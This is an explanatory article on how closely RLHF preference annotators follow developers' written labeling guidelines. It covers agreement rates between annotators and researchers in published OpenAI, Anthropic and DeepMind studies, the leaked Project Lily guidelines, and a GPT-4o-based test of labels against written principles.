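# How faithfully preference annotators apply written labeling guidelines

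## How preference labels are made and what following the guidelines means

Preference annotation is the work of comparing answers that an AI system gives to the same prompt and recording which one is better. Companies that develop chatbots pay people to do this and then train their models on the results, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The general term for these people is annotators, but developers also call them labelers, raters or AI trainers. Each judgment of which answer is better is a comparison, and the recorded verdict is a label.

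The developer normally gives annotators guidelines, which are written instructions on which answer to prefer and why. Adherence is how closely the labels match those guidelines. It matters because in this method the model trains on the labels and not on the guidelines. If the guidelines rank a true answer above a pleasing one but annotators keep choosing the pleasing one, training pushes the chatbot towards pleasing answers.

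### From prompt to training signal

The developer picks a prompt, uses a model to generate two or more answers, and writes the guidelines. It usually then hands the task to a vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators. On one current OpenAI project, the recruiting firm Crossing Hurdles finds the annotators and a second firm, Mercor, pays them, according to *Oui, il y a vraiment des humains chez OpenAI*, an article on the French technology site Clubic. The annotator reads the prompt and the answers and enters a label, which a reviewer may then check. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* describes such reviewers on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Gold items, which are tasks with a known correct label mixed unmarked among the ordinary ones, provide another check.

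InstructGPT, an older system, is the clearest example of what happens to the labels next. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* how OpenAI trained this model to follow users' instructions. They hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test and had annotators rank sets of answers, where a ranking of four answers contains six comparisons. They used rankings for some 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer the annotators would prefer. The reward model gives any answer a score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

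Reward models of this kind usually rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The chance that an annotator picks A depends only on A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, two points give 88%, and three points give 95%.

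Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from labels. Each comparison has a penalty of −ln σ(r_winner − r_loser), and training adjusts the reward model to make the total penalty small. The penalty is about 0.13 if the reward model already scores the winner two points above the loser and about 2.13 if it scores the winner two points below, so a label that contradicts the current scores has a large effect on them.

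The formula does not account for the guidelines. If 100 annotators compare the same two answers and 70 choose A, the lead for A that best fits these labels is ln(70/30), or about 0.85 points, whether the other 30 misread the guidelines, ignored them, or made a reasonable call on a close case. The same is true of direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

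### What current guidelines look like: Project Lily

Developers seldom publish their guidelines in full, so the most recent look at guidelines in use comes from a leak. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published in September by the technology site 404 Media, describes instruction guides, internal chat channels and a rating system from an OpenAI project. Hundreds of contractors on the project read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the chatbot's answers. One guide defines an excellent response as one that grasps what the user wants, gives helpful, accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

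The annotator first reads the user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of what that user has asked ChatGPT before, then summarizes what the user is asking for, and finally rates and critiques a set of answers. According to Clubic, the summary is one sentence long, there are four answers to compare, and the annotator must point out at least three things that match or miss the behavior OpenAI expects. The annotator scores each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justifies the choice in writing. Answers on medical, legal or financial matters call for extra care if they give no sources. The scores also rank the answers, since one with a 6 is rated above one with a 4.

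Much of the guidance concerns manner. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* lists less flattery of the user, fewer emojis and less "AI-speak" among the targets. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but it may not claim experiences it cannot have had, such as working as a chef. It is much easier to check whether a label followed some of these rules than others. Anyone can see whether a response contains an emoji, but two careful people can read the same guide and still disagree about how much warmth is appropriate.

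One of the workers also said that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of the 404 Media report. This is a single anonymous, second-hand account, so it is weak evidence of how bad the problem is. But changing the guidelines during a project does make it harder to measure how well annotators follow them, because a label that follows the guidelines one week can violate them the next. Anyone who checks old labels needs the version that applied when they were made.

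### A worked comparison

Suppose a user asks whether 2100 will be a leap year. (This example and its guidelines are invented.) Answer A reads: "No. A century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, and 2100 is not." Answer B is four paragraphs long, with headings. It explains why calendars need leap years, mentions Julius Caesar and Pope Gregory XIII, and confidently but wrongly concludes that 2100 will be a leap year because it is divisible by four.

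The guidelines contain two rules. Annotators should prefer an answer that gets the user's question right over one that gets it wrong, and between two correct answers, they should prefer the more informative one. Under the first rule, the label here is A, and the second rule doesn't apply.

To get there, the annotator has to know or look up the rule about century years and apply the two rules in order. B can look good at a glance because of its length, headings and assured tone. These are surface cues, visible features that can sway a label without bearing on what the guidelines ask for. An annotator who sincerely picks B because it looks like more work went into it has still departed from the guidelines.

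The same two answers are harder to judge under other guidelines. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated sample from the vendor, has annotators rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. A wrong answer hardly helps the user, so A should still rank first. But an annotator who takes helpfulness to mean detail could put B first and cite the order of the criteria in defense. The outcome is even less certain on Project Lily. One guide calls for accurate assistance, yet according to Tom's Hardware the project does not grade factual accuracy beyond obvious mistakes. The leap-year slip is obvious to someone who knows the rule about centuries, but it may not be to others. Whether a label is faithful therefore depends on the particular guidelines the annotator was given.

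### Whose standard the annotator applies

In the leap-year case the annotator's own taste counts for nothing. That is the developer's choice, and some developers have chosen otherwise.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguished two purposes a labeling project can have. In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines set out one standard and annotators apply it whether or not they agree with it. In descriptive annotation, the developer wants to know what annotators themselves think, as in a survey. Disagreement between two annotators in a prescriptive project shows that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate, while in a descriptive project it may be the very information the developer wants.

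They illustrated the contrast with an experiment in which three groups of 20 annotators labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The second group answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third group answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

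| Instructions | Average agreement between annotators | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Chance-corrected agreement rescales the raw figure so that 0 is the level expected from random labeling and 1 is perfect agreement. The bottom row is the most informative because it shows that asking people to apply a standard did not improve agreement when the standard was a short definition. The disagreements also fell on much the same posts as in the opinion group. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with thin instructions fall back on their own views, which seems right. However, these results may not carry over to comparing two long chatbot answers, which is a messier task than making a yes-or-no judgment about hate speech in a short post. Annotators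 can also agree with one another while all misreading the guidelines in the same way, so 0.78 measures consistency and only suggests adherence.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that preference annotators can play. Under extension, they judge as the developer would, given the time. Under evidence, their judgments inform the developer about a fact or the views of a community. Under authority, they have a say in how the system should behave because they represent the public, as a jury or a small legislature might. Each role suits different questions and calls for different checks.

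| Role | A question that fits it | Checks that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | Gold labels from the developer; agreement between annotators |
| Evidence about a fact | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Agreement between annotators |
| Evidence about people's views | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Neither |
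| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Neither |

Extension, which is Röttger's prescriptive case, is the only role in which a personal preference is in itself a departure from the guidelines. In the other roles, the developer has not set an answer for the label to depart from. A label can still be wrong, because an annotator can be mistaken about a fact or can give a private opinion when the question was about most people.

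This affects how to read well-known datasets. Coyne counts InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they rejected candidate annotators who agreed with them too rarely. Coyne counts Anthropic's preference work of the same year as evidence. Its researchers did not want to prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean and, in a line Coyne quotes, "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". If annotators on that project favored long answers, that alone doesn't show they broke a rule.

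Many projects blur the two purposes. The sample from Mercor opens with the aim of learning which responses people prefer, then fixes three criteria and their order. An annotator who likes charming, slightly inaccurate answers therefore gets contradictory instructions. Coyne sees the same fault in the InstructGPT instructions, which told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without settling whose idea of those words to use. He suggests that this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree, but offers no data. InstructGPT is perhaps not the best example, since its researchers answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Still, the short-definition group in the hate speech experiment behaved as Coyne's argument would predict.

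### How a label can depart from the guidelines

When the developer does want annotators to apply its own standard, a label can depart from the written guidelines in several ways. The leap-year comparison can illustrate all of them.

Guidelines may be ambiguous or may not cover a case. Suppose B had been right about 2100 but had given the wrong century for Pope Gregory's reform. The two invented rules cover errors on the user's question but not errors in incidental details. One annotator might mark B down while another rewards it for being informative. Strictly speaking, neither has failed to follow the guidelines, because the guidelines don't determine a label here. Röttger and colleagues regard such gaps as inevitable, since nobody can write guidelines that settle every possible item.

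An annotator may also misread clear guidelines. Someone who remembers "the more informative one wins" but forgets that it applies only between correct answers will choose B in good faith. This is more likely when the guidelines are long or the interface makes them awkward to consult.

An annotator may also know the rule but skip it to save time. Checking the century rule takes a minute, so the annotator may rely on a surface cue that takes a second to notice, such as B being longer. Much of the influence of surface cues comes from this shortcut. In the extreme case, the annotator doesn't read the answers at all. One contractor who has trained models for several companies admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer, according to IBTimes Australia's account of 404 Media's reporting. Deliberately picking the worst answer goes beyond saving time, and one anonymous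 confession isn't enough to establish how common either habit is.

An annotator may instead understand the first rule but disagree with it, believing that a user learns more from four paragraphs of history with one slip than from two curt sentences. Choosing B for that reason departs from the guidelines in a prescriptive project but is a good answer in a descriptive one. The annotator may not be aware of the disagreement. Röttger and colleagues cite research on hate speech labels in which explicit prompts reduced annotators' racial bias but did not remove it.

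Finally, the label may come from someone or something other than the annotator. An annotator can paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their work for doing this. Such a label may well be correct, but it carries no information about whether the annotator applied the guidelines.

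Each cause needs a different remedy. A gap in the guidelines requires new text, a misreading requires training, a skipped check requires more time or closer supervision, and a disagreement requires either persuasion or different annotators. Yet in the leap-year case, any of these causes can produce the same label, a vote for B. A vote for A, the correct label, is also weak evidence that the annotator followed the guidelines, because someone who always picks the shorter answer would choose A without reading them.

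## Agreement between annotators and the researchers who wrote the guidelines

A single label is weak evidence of whether annotators follow the guidelines, but over a few hundred comparisons a developer can count how often they pick the answer the guidelines call for. Someone has to determine which answer that is, and several developers have given this job to the researchers who wrote the guidelines. The researchers and the annotators label the same sample of comparisons, and the agreement rate is the share of labels that match.

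The researchers' own labels are a sensible standard for checking whether annotators follow the guidelines, because the researchers know what they meant. But guidelines leave many comparisons open, and the researchers have to decide those using their own judgment. An annotator who makes a different but equally defensible call counts as a mismatch. The agreement rate therefore measures how well annotators reproduce the researchers' choices, which is a less accurate measure of adherence where the guidelines are vague.

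### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement rates are hard to compare when tasks offer different numbers of options. Someone who picks at random between two answers will match the researcher half the time, but with four answers the figure is only a quarter. The usual correction is:

chance-corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Corrected for chance, an agreement rate of 77% on two-way choices becomes (0.77 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.54, and a rate of 38% on four-way choices becomes (0.38 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.17.

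### OpenAI's summarization projects

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI had annotators from the vendor Scale AI choose the best of four texts for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In one task, the texts continued a passage from a book, and annotators were asked to pick the most positive and happy one. In another, the texts were summaries of Reddit posts. The guidelines for each task were only a few lines long, but the researchers also supplied about 100 example comparisons that they had labeled themselves.

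Once the labels were in, the researchers sampled 100 queries that five different annotators had answered, and two of the researchers labeled each one.

| Who agrees with whom | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random responses | 25% | 25% |
| Two annotators | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| A researcher and an annotator | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

After correction for chance, the annotators' agreement with the researchers is 0.25 on sentiment and 0.17 on summaries, while the researchers' agreement with each other is just under 0.5 on both. (The main text of the paper gives 38% and 46% as the rates between researchers and annotators, which contradicts this table from its appendix. The table is probably right. Those two figures have the narrow margin, which fits the annotators, since they had many more queries in common than the 100 that the researchers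 labeled.)

The researchers attributed much of the problem to speed. They were retraining the model continuously and needed labels quickly, so by the time Scale AI identified a poor annotator through hidden test items, the researchers had already trained the model on some of that person's labels.

The following year, several of the same researchers switched to large batches of two-way comparisons and worked much more closely with the annotators, as described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They compared many summaries themselves, hired a few annotators to do the same, and discussed the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. After some of these comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers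 kept the annotators who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

During the main work, 10–20% of each annotator's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see where annotators disagreed and show them those cases. Annotators asked questions in a shared chat room and at office hours, and some discussed disagreements with the researchers on video calls. They also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the original post, which brought out ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. The researchers fired the lowest performers.

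The guidelines listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of weight, beginning with whether it captures the essence of the post. According to the guidelines, there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading one quality against another, and annotators would learn to make these tradeoffs through practice and feedback. Annotators therefore learned part of the standard from the researchers' corrections, so a high agreement rate on this project reflects the coaching as well as the written guidelines.

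The rate was much higher. On comparisons between two summaries from the same model, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). These margins are one standard error, so the difference between the two rates could be due to chance. The 77% covers the kind of comparison that the researchers had labeled most often. Stiennon and colleagues estimated a lower rate of 73% (±3 points) over everything used to train the reward model.

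Both figures exclude comparisons in which either person had no preference, which removes some of the closest comparisons and probably raises the agreement rate. The change from 2019 to 2020 has several possible causes, including simpler choices, better training, the dismissal of weak annotators and the treatment of ties, and nobody tested them separately.

Agreement also varied widely with the difficulty of the comparison. The least proficient annotators matched researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from one highly trained model. The most proficient matched them about 85% of the time on the easiest. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. When they had discussed the comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. This could be because discussion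 corrected careless mistakes or because one researcher simply persuaded the other.

### WebGPT and Anthropic's assistant

In OpenAI's *WebGPT* study, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had annotators compare longer answers that a model wrote after searching the web. The researchers completed about 100 of the tasks themselves and gave the same tasks to every annotator. Researchers and annotators agreed 74% of the time, and annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time. If one person chose a tie and the other preferred one answer, that counted as half a match. This rule raises chance agreement slightly. For example, if each person calls a fifth of comparisons ties, random labeling gives 52% agreement instead of 50%.

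Nakano and colleagues tried to make the comparisons unambiguous. Annotators had to judge whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge, not whether it was true. The guidelines ranked the criteria for the final verdict, starting with whether the answer contained unsupported information. The interface let annotators mark every claim for support and relevance, and a comparison took about ten minutes on average. Yet the agreement rate was about the same as for short Reddit summaries. One reason may be that for most of the project the detailed steps were required only 10% of the time, and otherwise annotators could go straight to the final verdict. The answers were also longer and harder to judge than the summaries, so the procedure may have helped without raising agreement above the rate for summaries.

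The lowest two-way figure comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which reports about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its annotators on about 320 comparisons. The researchers called this poor. They had chosen annotators for the quality of their writing and had not filtered them by agreement.

| Source | Task | Options | Agreement with researchers | Chance-corrected |
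|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Sentiment | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Summaries | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries, one subset | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries, training data | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Nakano and colleagues | Answers with references | 2, with ties | 74% | About 0.48 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Chat | 2 | About 63% | 0.26 |

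Anthropic had largely left annotators to interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, so the last row does not show a failure to follow instructions. The sample may also have been unusually hard, since the reward model was several points less accurate at predicting annotators' choices on it than on the full test set.

### From agreement to accuracy

An annotator who matches the researchers 77% of the time isn't necessarily wrong the other 23% of the time, since some of the mismatches will be the researchers' mistakes. A simple model gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose that every two-way comparison has one correct label, that each researcher finds it with probability r, and that people make their mistakes independently of one another. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so a rate of 73% means:

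r² + (1 − r)² = 0.73

This gives r ≈ 0.84. An annotator who is right with probability a agrees with a researcher under the same two conditions:

ar + (1 − a)(1 − r) = 0.77

With r at 0.84, a comes out at about 0.90. On this model the annotators were more accurate than the people checking them.

Under the model, a perfect annotator would match a researcher whenever the researcher was right, which is 84% of the time. The maximum agreement rate is therefore 84%, higher than the researchers' 73% agreement with each other. A rate of 77% is fairly close to that maximum, and a rate above 84% would be a sign that something in the model is wrong.

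However, the 90% estimate of the annotators' accuracy is sensitive to the researchers' own agreement rate. The estimate would rise to 94% if that rate were one standard error lower (69%) and fall to 87% if it were one standard error higher (77%).

The model also overestimates accuracy when comparisons vary in difficulty. If half of the comparisons are so easy that everyone gets them right and the other half are so close that everyone in effect tosses a coin, two researchers will agree 75% of the time. Under the model, that rate implies that each is right about 85% of the time, when the true figure is 75%. Agreement in the summarization project ranged from about 65% to 85% depending on the difficulty of the comparison and the skill of the annotator, so the 90% figure is probably too high.

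### Errors that annotators and researchers share

The assumption of independent mistakes matters even more. In the leap-year comparison, if the length and headings of answer B sway both the annotator and the researcher, both choose B and their labels match. The match raises the agreement rate and, under the model, counts as evidence that both were right.

Annotators and researchers can agree on a label that violates the guidelines. Anthropic told its annotators that "lying isn't helpful", but according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. A researcher who labels the same answers without clicking on the links could easily make the same mistake.

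In the extreme case, agreement rates contain no information about how faithfully annotators apply the guidelines. Suppose that everyone, including the researchers, tends to prefer the longer answer, and that each label reflects that preference, with some noise, and not the guidelines. The agreement rates could be exactly the same, and the model would still give 84% and 90%, but these would be the rates at which people pick the longer answer.

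When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority label of three annotators, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. This is close to the model's prediction of about 78%, which assumes independence and uses the 72% rate at which annotators agreed with each other. Anthropic's largest reward model, trained only on annotators' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, presumably because training averaged out some of their individual mistakes. Both results suggest that a good part of the disagreement is random and can be removed by collecting more labels. But averaging labels only recovers the answer people tend to share, and neither result can show that the guidelines call for that answer.

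The model fits the 2019 summaries much less well. Researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time and with annotators 38% of the time. If wrong choices fall evenly on the three wrong options, two annotators should agree only about 30% of the time, but they agreed 46% of the time. The annotators seem to have shared a standard that the researchers did not. Ziegler and colleagues plausibly suggested that some annotators mainly checked whether a summary copied from the post, because this check was quick. On sentiment, the model predicts 35% agreement between annotators and the observed rate was 38%, so there is little sign of a shared shortcut there.

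A developer that measures all three rates can sometimes catch errors that annotators share. To catch errors that the researchers also make, the developer needs another standard, such as a verified fact or a rule that requires no judgment.

### Selecting annotators by agreement

A developer might get better labels by hiring only people who agree closely with the researchers, if that agreement is a sign of quality. DeepMind took this approach for GopherCite, a system that answers questions and quotes its sources. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked candidates to judge whether each answer was plausible, whether its quotation supported it, and which of two answers they preferred. Candidates had to match the researchers at least 85% of the time, excluding ties. Of the first 100 candidates, 24 passed. Three more rounds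 brought the pool to 113 people, who supplied all the training data.

The 85% is an entry requirement, and the pool's agreement on later work was probably lower. The first-round test had 20 comparisons, so a candidate needed 17 matches on preferences if there were no ties. Someone whose long-run rate is 75% would get at least that many about 23% of the time. The other two judgments made passing by luck harder, but any short test with a high bar admits some people who scored above their usual rate.

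OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT was looser and had a different purpose. Ouyang and colleagues expected some prompts to be sensitive and wanted annotators who would notice. They checked how often candidates agreed with researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, with a soft cutoff of 75% on each. They also scored the answers candidates wrote to delicate prompts, aiming for 6 out of 7, and asked which topics and cultural groups candidates felt able to judge. The final choice was subjective. As with GopherCite, the 75% applied to candidates and doesn't measure the training labels.

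The screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group, hired from the same vendors without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). The gap is too large to be due to chance, and it is the opposite of what one would expect if screening had produced a more uniform standard.

This doesn't show that screening made the labels worse. OpenAI had looked for a team that could collectively spot sensitive content for many different groups, and such a team may well disagree more. The two groups also did different work. The unscreened annotators produced none of the training data, and the guidelines for training put helpfulness first, while those for the final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Some of the gap could therefore come from easier comparisons or a clearer order of priorities. Agreement between annotators is also a poor substitute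 for comparing their labels with the researchers' own, as the 2019 summaries suggest.

Stiennon and colleagues found that removing annotators with low agreement rates after labeling didn't improve the reward model, and dropping low-confidence labels made it less accurate. This is probably because random mistakes partly cancel out in training, so a noisy label is still better than none. However, they had already fired the worst performers, and they judged the reward model by how well it predicted human preferences. A mistake that most annotators make would not lower its score, because the test labels would contain the same mistake.

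### Task format and the people who label

How a developer poses the question can change agreement as much as the choice of annotators does. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall verdict. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, and their agreement with the researchers also rose.

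This makes sense, because an overall verdict requires each annotator to decide how much helpfulness is worth how much risk, and people will weigh these differently unless the guidelines settle it. Ziegler and colleagues noticed the same problem in 2019. Their annotators often had to choose between summaries with different faults, and the researchers said they also struggled to be consistent. They suggested asking annotators to describe a fault or propose a correction, since two people who disagree about the worst fault may still accept that the other has found one. Someone still has to make the trade-off after the question is split, but in *Safe RLHF* the developers did this during training, so the annotators no longer had to guess the right balance.

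Some labeling formats are confusing. In an early version of Anthropic's safety task, annotators had to provoke the model into harmful behavior but select its least harmful response. They sometimes mixed up the two goals, and the company later asked them to select the more harmful response. Ziegler and colleagues also had trouble with their first format, ratings from 1 to 10, because two good annotators would often use the scale differently. If most scores were 7 or 8, a careless annotator could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Project Lily's scores from 1 to 7 may have the same problems, although using them only to rank the answers would correct for differences in how annotators use the scale.

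Agreement also depends on who does the labeling. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' control over their own decisions, had 468 workers from the recruitment site Prolific score 900 answers. Each worker's scores agreed only weakly with the average of the other workers' scores, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average human score agreed better with the scores of o3, an OpenAI model, at 0.58. The researchers tended to side with o3 when they reviewed cases where it and the workers disagreed, and they suggested that the workers may have lacked specialist knowledge or time. The result can't be compared directly with the developers' figures because these were crowdworkers scoring single answers. It still suggests that a short task description isn't enough to make a general pool of workers judge as the researchers would.

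The developers' agreement rates date from 2019 to 2022, when models were much weaker. Comparisons have probably become harder since then. In 2020, agreement was lowest, even among researchers, when both summaries came from the same highly trained model, and Anthropic's reward model predicted annotators' choices less well when both answers were good. If that pattern holds, annotators comparing two strong answers today will match researchers less often than the older figures suggest, even if they follow the guidelines just as carefully.

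## Comparing labels with the written rules, rule by rule

Researchers can misapply their own guidelines, so an annotator's label may match theirs and still break a written rule. A more direct test of adherence is to work out, for each rule, which of two answers follows it better, and then check whether the annotator chose that answer. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on two public datasets of human preferences.

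Neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it, so the researchers took 21 from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that used public input to write principles for a chatbot. Each is one sentence long. One is that the AI should not say racist or sexist things, and another is that it should be as helpful to the user as possible.

### How the test works

The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as the judge. For every principle and every pair of answers, they gave it the user's prompt, the principle and both answers, and asked which answer followed the principle more closely. The model could also reply that neither clearly did or that the principle was irrelevant. Models sometimes favor whichever answer comes first, so the researchers asked again with the order reversed. They found this bias in 0.7% of cases on one dataset and 3% on the other, and excluded those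 cases.

Each pair of answers then falls into one of three groups:

- Consensus: at least one principle favors an answer, and no principle favors the other one.
- Conflict: at least one principle favors each answer.
- Indifference: no principle favors either answer.

Only consensus settles what the label should be. In the other two cases annotators have to use discretion, which for Buyl and colleagues means the latitude to decide which answer is better. They call a label arbitrary if it goes against a consensus, and they measure how often this happens:

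arbitrariness = consensus pairs labeled against the consensus / all labeled consensus pairs

Someone who labeled by tossing a coin would score about 50%.

### Three principles and two answers

Suppose a user asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit without giving a reason. (The answers are invented, but the principles are from the list of 21.) Answer A reads: "Often not. Many places require landlords to list the damage in writing, so ask for that list first." The table compares it with three versions of answer B.

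| Answer B | Be helpful | Don't act as if giving official professional advice | Don't be threatening | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No. As your lawyer, I advise you to sue." | A | A | Neither | Consensus for A |
| "As your lawyer, I advise you to ask for the list, set a deadline in writing, and go to small claims court if he ignores it." | B | A | Neither | Conflict |
| "Usually no. Landlords in many places have to itemize the damage in writing, so start by requesting that." | Neither | Neither | Neither | Indifference |

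In the top row, a vote for B is arbitrary. In the middle row, the annotator has to decide whether useful detail outweighs pretending to be a lawyer, and either label is acceptable. In the bottom row, either label is also acceptable, but none of the principles can explain the choice.

The top row would still be a consensus if the model had found no difference in helpfulness, because a verdict on one principle is enough, even if the other 20 are irrelevant. This matters because each of the 21 principles favored neither response on more than half of the pairs.

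### What the labels looked like

The first dataset was the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected for its 2022 assistant. The second was PKU-SafeRLHF, whose annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately and also gave an overall preference. Between 15% and 20% of pairs were conflicts, and the rest were consensus or indifference. The last column below shows the share of labels that matched the consensus, with the usual correction for chance.

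| Dataset | What annotators judged | Arbitrariness | Chance-corrected agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Overall preference | 28.9% | 0.42 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Overall preference | 14.4% | 0.71 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 20.0% | 0.60 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety | 14.0% | 0.72 |

The 28.9% is a share of consensus pairs only, so at most about a quarter of all the HH-RLHF labels went against a consensus.

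Some of the disagreement may arise because annotators had to choose. The datasets record a preference for every pair, so an annotator who thought two answers were equally good had to guess, and half of those guesses would be arbitrary by this measure. If annotators guessed on 40% of consensus pairs and were right on all the others, arbitrariness would be 20%. The researchers also had other AI models choose between the answers, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an arbitrariness of only 9.3% on HH-RLHF. But the models could decline to choose, and the measure ignored the pairs on which they did, so the comparison makes the human annotators look worse than they were.

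But guessing is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement. Two reward models that the researchers trained on the HH-RLHF labels disagreed with the consensus 21.8% and 22.9% of the time. Random guesses tend to cancel out in training, so if guessing were the only problem, the reward models should have followed the consensus much more closely than the annotators did. Either the annotators shared some tendencies that the principles do not capture, or GPT-4o's verdicts were often wrong, or the reward models made many mistakes. The reward models' mistakes must account for some of the disagreement, since they predicted annotators' choices only about 75% of the time.

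### When the model's verdict is wrong

Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that judging even one principle can take discretion. GPT-4o's overall preferences went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but GPT-4o had also produced the consensus, so this agreement isn't evidence that the consensus was right.

One of their published examples shows how much a single verdict can matter. A user insists that companies shouldn't hire mentally ill people because they are unreliable. The annotator preferred a short reply asking whether a person should be "reliable" in a job to a long one arguing that hiring people with untreated mental health problems for certain jobs is a really bad idea. GPT-4o judged that the short reply better avoided harm and professional advice, but that the long reply better followed the principle that an AI should never provide information unless it is very confident the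 information is valid. The second verdict is hard to defend, since the short reply provides no information. Without it, the pair would have been a consensus, and the annotator's choice would have agreed with it. GPT-4o also found no difference between the replies on the principle that covers protection against discrimination, which seems at least as relevant.

Using 21 principles makes mistaken verdicts more of a problem. Suppose no principle bears on a pair, but the model wrongly finds a difference 1% of the time on each principle, independently. The chance of at least one mistaken verdict is then 1 − 0.99²¹, or about 19%. Most pairs with a mistaken verdict would have only one, which would count as a consensus, and annotators would disagree with it about half the time.

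A simple model gives an idea of how much such errors could inflate the results. Let d be the true rate at which labels go against the principles and e the rate at which the model's consensus points to the wrong answer. If the two kinds of error are independent, then:

observed arbitrariness = d(1 − e) + e(1 − d)

| Error rate of the model's consensus | True rate on HH-RLHF | True rate on PKU-SafeRLHF, overall preference |
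|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| 6% | 26.0% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 23.6% | 5.5% |

Nobody has measured e for this test, but OpenAI has figures for a similar task. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) had models check whether an answer fit simple descriptions, such as containing a short apology. The largest model, comparable in size to GPT-4, matched the researchers' own labels 94% of the time on average, and the smallest matched them 44% of the time. The researchers had refined the models' instructions using the same labeled examples, so the figures may be somewhat too high. Newer models are probably better at this, but deciding which of two answers does more to avoid harm is much harder than checking for an apology.

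An error rate of 6% would leave most of the HH-RLHF result intact but eliminate about a third of the PKU-SafeRLHF result. The true rates could also be higher than the observed ones, because annotators can make the same mistakes as GPT-4o or the researchers, such as favoring the longer answer.

### Principles the annotators never saw

The choice of principles is a more serious problem than the model's errors. Anthropic's annotators mostly used their own ideas of helpfulness and harm and had no list of 21 principles to follow. The 28.9% reflects how far their idea of a better answer differed from GPT-4o's interpretation of a list taken from elsewhere, so it doesn't measure adherence.

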